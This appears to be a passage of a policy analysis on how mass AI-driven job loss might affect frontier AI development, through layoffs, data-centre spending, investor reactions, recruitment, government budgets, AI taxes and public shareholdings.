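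Other technology companies have cut staff while investing in AI. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) lists 30,000 jobs at Amazon in two rounds, nearly 11,000 at Dell and 30,000 at Oracle, though other reports give Oracle's figure as a maximum. Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 7 percent of its American employees, according to LeadDev (2026). Between January and late April 2026, technology companies laid off more than 92,000 people. If each had cost as much as a Meta employee, which is unlikely, the layoffs would save $46 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to invest about 16 times that amount in 2026.

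Oracle may be an exception. It is the only one of the five biggest builders without large cash reserves, according to The Decoder, so savings on staff matter more to it.

Layoffs made to fund AI investment are different from job losses caused by AI replacing workers. Because the investment came before these layoffs, they are only weak evidence that job loss speeds up AI development, though they are good evidence that executives will cut staff to keep building AI.

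### Revenue from employers

AI companies would benefit from job displacement mainly through what other employers pay them. Anthropic depends on these payments the most, with about 80 percent of its revenue coming from businesses in late 2025. But revenue from businesses doesn't measure the wages AI has replaced, because a company that subscribes to a coding assistant may keep all its programmers. AI companies don't publish a figure that measures those wages.

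Meta's funding for frontier models depends on consumer spending instead. Advertising supplied $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter. Advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend, so mass job loss could reduce Meta's revenue even while it raised Anthropic's.

In the example of five million replaced workers, AI suppliers received an extra $100 billion a year in revenue, before the cost of running the models. That is about a seventh of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

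### Spending that outruns income

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks those four companies' plans. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. It puts the total for the year at as much as $828 billion, including up to $88 billion for SpaceX.

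Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Spending grew by about 70 percent a year and cash flow by about 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The table lists Epoch AI's date for each company beside what Quiroz-Gutierrez reports for that quarter.

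| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spending overtakes cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Around mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | Early 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |
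| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |

Alphabet and Meta crossed the line earlier than the trend implied, and Meta was a year early. The gap is not closing, although one quarter can be unusual and Meta counts some lease payments that Epoch AI leaves out.

The gap between spending and cash flow would widen quickly if the trends continued. Each year, spending would grow by a factor of 1.7 and cash flow by a factor of 1.23, so cash flow would cover about 72 percent of spending one year after the crossover and 52 percent after two. Investors and lenders would have to supply the rest. Epoch AI warns that this is simple extrapolation, and that AI could raise cash flow faster if it proved profitable enough. All five companies still make money, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use.

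Outside money has been available so far. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Amazon needed the money because its free cash flow had shrunk. The Next Web (2026) reports that its twelve-month free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in early 2026, even though its operations brought in 30 percent more cash.

Frontier development is more sensitive to mass job loss now that technology companies can no longer pay for everything themselves. An investor deciding whether to finance a data center that opens in 2029 has to guess what customers will be able to pay then, and whether the government will let the company use it. Mass layoffs could change both guesses before they changed anyone's revenue.

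### The share falls of November 2026

AI shares had been falling for a month before the midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record high on October 6. On October 30 it lost 2.9 percent, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to those companies' spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and on November 5 the index fell 5.5 percent. Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, reports that this was its worst day since April 2025. The index regained less than a fifth of the loss the next day.

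President Trump blamed the fall on the Democrats' victory, and CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) also attributes it to worries that a new Congress could slow data center construction. Trading on November 4 is the best evidence for this. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the market rose strongly that day. But the power company Vistra fell 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centers, fell 13 percent, while some of the companies that pay for the data centers rose. Investors who had lost faith in AI itself would presumably have sold those shares too, so the pattern fits a narrower fear that builders would struggle to get permits.

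Investors had other reasons to sell by November 5. Asian markets had fallen overnight, and the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm dropped after weak earnings in the industry. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) adds that interest rates had risen since late summer and that investors doubted AI spending would pay off. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, had lost at least half their value since October 6, much of it before the vote. Politics probably triggered the November 5 fall, but investors were already nervous, and nobody can say how far stocks would have fallen in a calmer market.

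The episode shows how fast investors can react to public anger, though not that job loss scares them, because the voters' complaints were mostly about electricity, water and subsidies. Republican gains in the House took nine years to appear after Chinese imports surged, whereas AI shares reacted to an election in two days. Investors also seem to take voters more seriously than AI developers. On September 14, after AI executives had called for slower development, the Nasdaq fell by 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026), while the November 5 fall was about ten times as large.

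Reuters quotes the bank UBS's estimate that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the American data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, one year's additions make up 60 percent of the total at the end of that year, so losing 30 percent of those additions worldwide would leave the total 18 percent short. By the formula used above for data centers, the delay would be 2.6 months. It would be shorter if other countries kept building.

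A lower share price hurts a company when it wants to sell new shares, as Alphabet did, or pays its staff in shares, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. Meta gave employees $13.7 billion of shares in the first half of 2026. If its share price fell sharply, it would have to give out more shares or accept that its researchers were earning less.

Companies that rely on borrowing have less financial flexibility. On November 5 the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high, which suggests lenders would charge it more for the next loan. Larger companies can be affected too. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Reuters reports that Microsoft was also tightening its oversight of projects at Nebius and two similar firms.

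The technology analyst Dan Ives told Newsweek that investors had overreacted and that this was a "golden buying" opportunity. A month later, the Nasdaq was still slightly below its November 5 close, according to Xinhua. This was far from a collapse in financing, but it means that AI companies would enter a wave of mass layoffs with investors already questioning the purpose of their spending.

### Displacement in a recession

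A recession would bring the layoffs and the shortage of money at the same time. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu showed in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and assembly work, have disappeared mostly during recessions and have not come back. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found evidence that firms use recessions to reorganize. In the cities that the 2008 recession hit hardest, employers raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did, and kept them higher for years. Firms there also invested more in equipment.

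AI companies might therefore win customers fastest in a weak economy. But private research spending usually falls in recessions, although research employment grew through the Great Depression. The usual fall is puzzling, because a firm gives up few sales by moving people from production to research during a recession. In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), Gadi Barlevy argues that rivals soon copy a new product, so its inventor wants to launch it while customers are spending.

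In *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), Philippe Aghion and colleagues followed thousands of French firms and found that those with easy access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad times, while those that had trouble borrowing devoted a smaller share.

By this standard, AI developers would fare very differently. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year and could keep training models through a bad recession if its shareholders let it, but a developer that needs new investment every year could not. Meta, somewhere in between, had $90 billion in cash and securities in June 2026, but if its advertising revenue fell by 10 percent, it would lose about $24 billion a year, six times what it saves from its job cuts. Google's revenue grew by about 8 percent in 2009 while most of the advertising industry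 shrank, but it was still taking business from newspapers then. Google and Meta are now so large that they would find it harder to escape a general fall in advertising.

A recession might also move compute toward the strongest developers. If smaller companies canceled orders and stopped renting chips, compute prices would fall, and developers that still had cash could train larger models for the same money. Total AI investment could then drop by more than frontier development did. But a company short of cash would be tempted to use its chips to serve paying customers and put off the next training run, which brings in no revenue until it is finished.

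On these figures, investors seem to matter more than saved wages, at least in the first year or two. If the four largest spenders cut their capital spending by a seventh, they would cancel out the $100 billion that suppliers would gain from replacing five million workers. A cut of that size is not extreme for an industry that has nearly doubled its spending in a year. A recession that frightened lenders would therefore probably slow frontier development, even if it led employers to replace workers with existing models faster. Saved wages could matter more later, once the new revenue had lasted long enough for investors to count on it.

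### Would displaced workers join the AI labs?

Layoffs at other companies give AI developers more people to choose from. Little good data exists on how many displaced programmers and scientists move into AI, and even less on how many join the few companies that train frontier models. Those companies employ only thousands of people. If one in fifty of the 92,000 technology workers laid off by April 2026 had joined them, they would have gained more than 1,800 recruits.

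However, the labs are probably short of specialists rather than workers in general. Meta's cost of share-based pay rose by 52 percent in the first half of 2026, while its headcount in June was 1 percent lower than a year earlier. This could have several explanations, but Meta appears to be competing hard for a few specialists while employing more ordinary staff than it wants. Hiring laid-off web developers would not relieve that kind of shortage.

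Researchers in neighboring fields might move into AI. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the share might be higher now. Mathematicians have the training to work on AI, and if they lose confidence in their field's future, some of the best young ones could join the AI companies responsible.

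The survey measures what people expect, though, and those who feel most threatened may have been the most likely to reply. People who leave academic mathematics could also go into finance, teaching or software. And if AI can do much of the mathematics they were trained to do, AI companies have less reason to hire them for it.

### Students and immigrants

Job loss could shrink the supply of researchers in the longer run by discouraging students from studying computing. After the dot-com crash, annual bachelor's degrees in computing in the United States fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009, according to federal education statistics. A similar decline may have begun. In a fall 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62 percent of the university departments that replied reported lower undergraduate enrollment in computing, although some students had moved to new degrees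 in AI.

The effect would take years to reach the labs. A student who chose nursing over computer science in 2026 would otherwise have finished a computer science degree around 2030 and might have finished a doctorate in the mid-2030s. If transformative AI arrives before then, the loss of these students will have had little effect on its development.

Limits on skilled immigration would work faster. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Job losses among American programmers would give politicians a reason to keep foreign researchers out. In September 2025, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee could deter a start-up or a university, but it is unlikely to deter a company that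 pays its researchers far more than that in shares each year.

A strict cap on immigration numbers would be harder to get around, but companies could still hire the same people in other countries. Britta Glennon found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023) that the American multinationals most affected by visa limits hired more people abroad, mainly in Canada, India and China. AI companies already have research offices in London and Zurich. They would probably lose some time and some good researchers because of immigration limits, which might also help Chinese developers keep researchers who would otherwise have left.

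Hostility to the industry could also deter recruits, but there is hardly any evidence on how many. The nearest precedent is from 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and its AI research continued. People who think AI is destroying their friends' livelihoods may well refuse to work on it. But a lab with many applicants and very high pay would lose little unless its leading researchers were among those who refused.

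### How much would extra recruits matter?

AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are therefore less valuable to the labs, because AI can already do the work they would be hired for. A lab that hired a hundred more programmers without adding chips would mostly have more people waiting to run experiments.

The few people who decide which experiments to run may have become more valuable, because each of them can now direct a large amount of automated work. If so, losing a dozen of them to a visa rule could hurt a lab more than thousands of layoffs elsewhere would help it. As agents do more of the research, a lab that can't pay for compute would also, in effect, have fewer researchers, even if many unemployed programmers apply.

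## Pressure on government budgets

Mass job loss would leave governments short of money just as more people needed help. They might try to speed up AI to increase economic growth. They might also tax the companies that profit from AI or become part-owners of them.

### How displacement strains a budget

When software replaces an employee, the government loses the income and payroll tax on the employee's wage and may have to pay unemployment benefits. It collects some tax on the employer's extra profit, but governments usually tax profits more lightly than wages.

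The US federal government depends heavily on taxing wages. In fiscal year 2025 it collected $5.2 trillion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of this. The share that comes from work is lower, because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. Payroll taxes, which fall almost entirely on work, supplied 33 percent. Corporate income tax supplied only 9 percent.

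Britain relies less on taxing wages than the US federal government does. Income tax and National Insurance, its payroll tax, bring in a little over 40 percent of public revenue, and value-added tax (VAT), a tax on most purchases, brings in about 15 percent. The comparison is rough because the British figures include local taxes and the American ones exclude state and city taxes. But laid-off British workers still pay VAT on what they buy, and the United States has no general federal tax on purchases.

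Suppose $500 billion a year moves from wages taxed at 30 percent to profits taxed at 15 percent, as it might if AI replaced the 5 million workers in the earlier example. The government loses $150 billion in tax on wages and gains $75 billion in tax on profits, a net loss of $75 billion. If benefits replace 30 percent of the lost pay, they cost another $150 billion.

Economic growth could make up this loss. CBO expects federal revenue to equal 17.5 percent of output in 2026, which implies an economy of about $32 trillion. If each additional dollar of output brings in 17.5 cents, output must rise by $429 billion, or 1.3 percent, to recover the $75 billion. Covering the benefits as well would take a 4 percent rise. The table applies the same assumptions to the medium and large shocks.

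| Displaced workers | Net tax lost | Benefits | Total cost per year | Extra output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million (medium shock) | $53 billion | $105 billion | $158 billion | 2.8 percent |
| 5 million | $75 billion | $150 billion | $225 billion | 4.0 percent |
| 10 million (large shock, lower end) | $150 billion | $300 billion | $450 billion | 8.0 percent |
| 28 million (large shock, upper end) | $420 billion | $840 billion | $1,260 billion | 22.5 percent |

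The costs would be lower if displaced workers had earned less than $100,000 or soon found other jobs. They would be higher if the saved wages escaped the 15 percent tax, which could happen if competition turned the savings into lower prices instead of profits, or if companies spent them on equipment and deducted the expense. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that fast write-offs combined with interest deductions can turn the tax on debt-financed investment into a subsidy. CBO expects corporate tax revenue to fall from $452 billion in 2025 to $404 billion in 2026, during an investment boom, partly because a 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once.

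Some analysts think the danger to the tax base is exaggerated. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, advises policymakers not to redesign taxes on the assumption that labor income will decline. There is some reason for calm about the medium shock, at least, because its $158 billion cost is less than a tenth of the $1.85 trillion deficit CBO already expects for 2026.

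Korinek and Lockwood are concerned with a much larger change, in which machines earn most of the income. In their model, the most that a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

Here *s* is labor's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If *s* is two-thirds and ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is 50 percent of output. Federal, state and local governments in the United States together collect about 25 percent. With the same ε, if labor's share fell below about 29 percent, labor taxes alone could not raise 25 percent of output at any tax rate. An economy could lose a tenth of its jobs and still have a labor share far above that level.

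### Would governments short of money push automation?

The argument that budget pressure would lead governments to support faster AI development depends on three premises: that growth hurts fewer people than higher taxes or spending cuts do, that AI is the most likely source of growth, and that governments can automate their own services.

The White House (2026) is already counting on growth. It projects federal receipts of $9.8 trillion in 2036, or 18.7 percent of output, largely because it assumes incomes will rise. CBO projects $8.3 trillion, or 17.8 percent. These figures imply that the White House expects the economy to be about 13 percent larger in dollar terms than CBO does. But a politician loses nothing by making an optimistic forecast, and the forecast doesn't show what the government would do to achieve that growth.

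Repairing a budget through growth is also less painless than the first premise suggests. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a scenario in which AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth in most of the private economy for 30 years, and all incomes rise in proportion. Output ends up 16 percent higher, and federal debt ends up 39 percentage points of GDP below the 175 percent that CBO projects.

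Only 2 of those 39 points come from revenue growing faster than output, while 30 come from spending growing more slowly than output. For example, Social Security raises existing retirees' pensions in line with prices, not wages, and CBO's methods hold down the projected growth of many other programs. So growth would help mainly if the government let benefits and services fall behind everyone else's income, and voters would probably demand the opposite after mass layoffs. Dynan and colleagues doubt that the savings would fully appear even in their benign scenario, because policymakers have tended to keep spending outside the largest benefit programs roughly stable relative to output.

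Governments can also borrow. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* counts only five years since 1962 in which federal receipts exceeded spending. There is less room to borrow now, and federal debt is on course to rise from 100 percent of GDP to a record 120 percent by 2036, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's summary, *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*. But a government that can still sell bonds can put off the choice between growth, taxes and cuts for years.

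In the 1930s, governments in the United States were desperate for revenue. The country repealed Prohibition in 1933, partly to tax alcohol, and about half the states introduced general sales taxes during the decade. Repeal is a precedent for lifting restrictions on an industry to raise revenue, but it didn't spare people from painful measures such as the sales taxes.

Official forecasters offer little support for the second premise, that AI is the most likely source of growth. Dynan and colleagues report that CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Politicians are more enthusiastic. Most of the parliamentary speeches about AI and work called for promoting AI, and hardly any called for compensation. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to reduce state regulation that he considered burdensome.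 But he did this when unemployment was low, and his usual argument is competition with China. Since a government will promote AI even without a budget crisis, it is hard to predict how much more a crisis would lead it to do.

One problem with the third premise is that a government can save less than a company does when it replaces a worker with AI. A company that replaces a $100,000 employee with a $30,000 AI system saves $70,000. A government that does the same also loses the $30,000 in tax the employee paid and, if she stays unemployed, pays her $30,000 in benefits, so it saves only $10,000. It saves the full $70,000 only if she finds another job at the same pay, which is least likely when many people are losing their jobs.

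Some governments expect large savings anyway. In its *State of digital government review* of January 2025, the British government estimated that fully digitizing public services could bring savings and productivity gains worth £45 billion a year. The American federal government has less to gain, because about 61 percent of its spending in 2026 is mandatory, mostly for pensions, health care and other benefits, and automating the administration of these benefits doesn't reduce the benefits themselves. States and cities employ most teachers, and Anthropic (2026) thinks teaching and care are among the jobs that may be harder to automate. Unions are also strong in these fields. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, insists on union approval for any technology that affects patient care, according to Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*.

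### Would the push reach frontier development?

Government support for AI prompted by budget pressure would mostly go to adoption rather than frontier development. The extra tax revenue comes from firms that use AI to produce more, and a tax office can process returns faster without the most capable model. Nearly every country also lacks a leading AI company for its government to support.

Such governments may see foreign AI as a drain on their budgets. If a British firm replaces an employee with an AI subscription from an American supplier, Britain loses the tax on the wage, while much of the tax on the supplier's profit goes to other governments. A British finance minister might still want firms to adopt AI to stay competitive, but would have little reason to want the supplier to train its next model sooner.

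The American government has more to gain from the suppliers, because it can tax their profits, their employees' pay and their shareholders' gains. The Congressional Research Service notes that income tax receipts rise when asset values increase, so a boom in AI shares raises federal revenue and a crash lowers it. California, home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, is even more exposed, because it gets much of its revenue from taxing the incomes of rich residents.

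A government short of money would also tend to help companies build compute in ways that require almost no public spending, such as quick permits, access to power and light regulation. Subsidies are harder to justify when schools are closing. The government might even try to end the tax write-off for equipment, since that would raise money from some of the richest companies in the world. The fiscal argument for acceleration is therefore strongest in the United States, where most frontier development takes place, but even there it supports quick permits and light regulation more than subsidies.

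### Taxes on AI

A government could also tax AI. Three kinds of tax come up most often. A token tax applies to the use of AI and is named after the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. A compute tax applies to chips or data centers, and a robot tax applies to each machine a company owns.

Korinek and Lockwood judge these taxes by the standard public finance rule that governments should tax what people consume, not what firms use to produce it. While people still buy most of what the economy makes, a tax on chips or robots would discourage useful investment. They therefore prefer charges on AI services that people buy for themselves. They see compute taxes as a second choice for when the government can't tax consumption enough, and they would exempt AI development. In their model, compute taxes become important only much later, when AI systems own much of the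 capital and use its output for purposes that involve no human consumption.

| Tax | Who pays | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax on personal use | People who subscribe to AI services | Small loss of revenue for AI companies |
| Token tax on business use | Employers that use AI at work | Larger loss of revenue, since businesses are Anthropic's main customers |
| Compute tax | Owners of chips and data centers | Direct rise in the cost of training, unless the law exempts it |
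| Robot tax | Owners of robots | Very small |

By this reasoning, a company that replaces its accountants with AI should pay no token tax, because the government will tax its customers when they buy the final product. This may be good economics, but it is unlikely to persuade people who lose their jobs to AI. Korinek and Lockwood also describe research that provides an economic argument against the exemption. In it, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that when redistributing income is costly, taxing technology that replaces labor can be worthwhile because it encourages inventors to build tools that make workers more productive. This incentive stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

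Following Korinek and Lockwood's advice would be hard in the United States. They calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all current American taxes. Even a small national sales tax would raise the price of groceries for people who had just lost their jobs. A charge on a few famous companies would win support far more easily, so Congress might well choose it even though economists like it least. Garekar reports that Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren has already called for higher taxes on data centers, corporations and capital gains.

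A compute tax large enough to cover the example's losses would probably delay frontier development by only a few months. To raise $75 billion a year from the five companies that planned to invest a combined total of up to $828 billion in 2026, the government would need to tax their investment at about 9 percent. If their budgets stayed the same, they could buy about 8 percent less, which would set compute back by 1.1 months under the formula used for data centers. Raising $225 billion would take a 27 percent tax and cause a delay of 3.1 months. A tax at a constant rate lowers the amount of compute but not its growth rate, so the delay doesn't build up over time. The delay could be much longer if the tax scared off the investors who now pay for part of the construction.

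Companies could also avoid the tax by putting their chips in another country. A tax on use is harder to avoid. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez) proposes charging it at the point of sale, so that a country can collect revenue wherever the model runs. That would suit a country like Britain, which has many AI users but few of the companies that train the largest models.

New taxes may also arrive late. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) points out that governments invented the modern income tax, and later the VAT, in response to major economic changes, sometimes late.

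### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Both companies say they want governments to share out the gains from AI. In an April 2026 passage quoted by Fortune, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and mentioned possible taxes on automated labor. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* adds a public wealth fund and a safety net that expands automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so they don't commit the company to paying any particular tax.

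Some of these ideas, such as expanding the electricity grid faster for AI, would speed up the building of compute. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also moved from supporting a basic income paid in cash to supporting "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power. A government that compensated displaced workers this way would have to secure a great deal of AI capacity, and its spending on benefits would become revenue for the AI industry.

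Anthropic sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it wants to give people wage insurance, training, and investment accounts that can hold shares in AI companies. At around 10 percent, the lower end of the large shock, it wants longer unemployment benefits and says it would support rules and incentives that slow how quickly firms displace workers. It wants these to apply to every firm, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". For unemployment above its historical peaks, Anthropic lists possible new sources of government revenue, including levies on AI companies' tokens, compute or revenue, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

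Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone somewhat further. He said that a basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic has also committed $350 million to research and fellowships, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which is less than 0.5% of the $75 billion annual tax loss.

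The rules on displacement would restrict deployment. Anthropic's economic framework would not limit training because of job losses, though the company proposes separate rules for dangerous models. The proposals also reflect the companies' interests, since a firm that expects public anger would much rather pay a tax than stop training. But the companies acknowledge that their technology may cost the public a lot of money, which makes it harder for them to oppose every bill that would collect some of it from them.

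### Public stakes in AI companies

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5 percent of its shares. The talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably require an act of Congress. OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would give up similar stakes. The government already owned 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares had risen by nearly 400 percent since the government invested.

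Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as insurance. If AI replaces much of the workforce, tax revenue falls but the shares become more valuable. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but people keep their jobs and pay tax on their wages. Unlike a compute tax, public ownership also doesn't make new data centers more expensive.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would provide very little insurance against lost tax revenue, however. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values the stake at $42.6 billion. If the government spent 4 percent of that each year, the $1.7 billion would cover about 2 percent of the $75 billion tax loss. Covering the whole loss at the same rate would take shares worth almost $1.9 trillion, more than twice OpenAI's value at the time.

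A small stake could still affect how the government treats the company. When the talks became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios notes that a shareholding would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. A delayed release would reduce the value of the government's shares and delay revenue that could pay for the next model. Tech Policy Press makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's public wealth fund, which would link social programs to the industry's success. If people's benefits came from AI profits, even displaced workers would have a reason to oppose a cap on training.

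A fund could weaken this link by selling its AI shares and investing across many industries, like Alaska's oil fund, which OpenAI's supporters cite as a model. But it would then provide less insurance against AI, because its value would rise less when AI companies prospered at workers' expense.

In June, Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a far larger stake through a one-time tax of 50 percent on AI companies' stock. The LPE Project, a law and political economy site whose contributors proposed the idea, says this would make the public owners "with a voice inside the nation's largest AI firms". A government with half the votes could stop a training run or order a larger one without passing any law, so the effect on development would depend on who held office.

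In theory, a levy on existing shares doesn't discourage new investment, because the money has already gone into the company. But this is true only if investors believe the government will never impose another one. Korinek and Lockwood consider the difficulty of convincing them a serious practical obstacle, and it would be worse for companies that need outside money every year.

A government that receives money from an industry may protect it from ruin and still adopt policies that reduce its sales, as American states did with tobacco. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay the states billions of dollars a year to settle lawsuits. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of state attorneys general then asked for a smaller bond.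 In the same years many states raised their cigarette taxes, which reduced smoking.

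## Timing, scenarios and the case for each answer

Voters, governments and investors take time to react to job loss. By the time they do, AI companies may have most of the work of building transformative AI left to do, or they may have nearly finished. The effect on frontier development therefore depends on whether the reaction or transformative AI comes first, and by how many years.

### Would job loss come first?

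The main reason to expect job loss before transformative AI is that AI companies need customers. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that investors will stop paying for ever larger models unless they can expect a profit, so a company has to sell one generation of models to raise money for the next. If employers buy those models to replace staff, layoffs will spread before the most capable models are built.

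But AI research could change before other work does. A lab can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends, and AI already writes most of the leading labs' code. Other employers move more slowly. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held in December 2025. Participants thought that legal uncertainty, distrust of the models and organizational inertia were holding firms back from using AI, even though the price of using certain frontier models had fallen by more than 99 percent. If labs automated their own research while other firms hesitated, models able to transform society could exist before most office workers had noticed much change. Automating research wouldn't inevitably lead to runaway progress, as participants also heard,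 because research brings diminishing returns and someone still has to check that new methods work.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, so some job loss would almost certainly come before it. But a cap on training can't hold back a model that a company has already trained. The effect on frontier development therefore depends on whether mass job loss begins before or after the transformative model is trained.

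### Forecasts for 2030

Most economists expect neither mass unemployment nor a transformed economy by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, they forecast unemployment of about 6 percent in 2030.

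From the November 2026 rate of 4 percent, this would be a medium shock, just large enough for the backlash Hall predicts. The unemployment rate would also exclude many of the people affected. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030, or by nearly 10 million people. The economists attributed roughly half of the decline to AI. A backlash could therefore start while the official rate was still below Hall's threshold.

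Dario Amodei has warned that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. He was describing a possibility, so his warning doesn't strictly contradict the economists' central estimate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute at Amodei's company, Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario that reaches his range. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed. These jobs employ about three-fifths of American workers, so the national unemployment rate would be around 11 percent even if nobody else were out of work.

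Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds only 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers imply about 4 percent fewer cognitive jobs by 2030. That is much closer to the modest scenario than to the extreme one.

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to improve a great deal but doubted that firms would use it quickly, pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Some technologists expect much faster change. Barhoumi and colleagues report that by December 2025, parts of the tech industry already considered eight to ten years a conservative estimate for artificial general intelligence. If Amodei is right about jobs and transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, the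 job losses will come only a few years before it.

### A labor movement against frontier research

Sterri and Skjelbred make the fullest argument that job loss could slow or even stop frontier development. They fear that advanced AI might destroy humanity and want a long-lasting ban on developing it. A serious AI accident might win support for a ban, but accidents are unpredictable, and companies can present them as glitches they have since fixed. Companies would find it harder to explain away millions of layoffs.

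Their argument requires job loss to be fast. When it is gradual, many people find other work, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for not having learned new skills. A sudden shock gives workers a common cause, and some may decide that retraining is pointless if AI will take the next job too. So far the evidence fits gradual job loss better. Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, wrote in October in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI had had "no apparent impact on the job market", and the hiring gap for young Americans has opened over several years. Job loss in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would probably be fast enough for the argument to apply, but almost all of that scenario's effects come after 2027.

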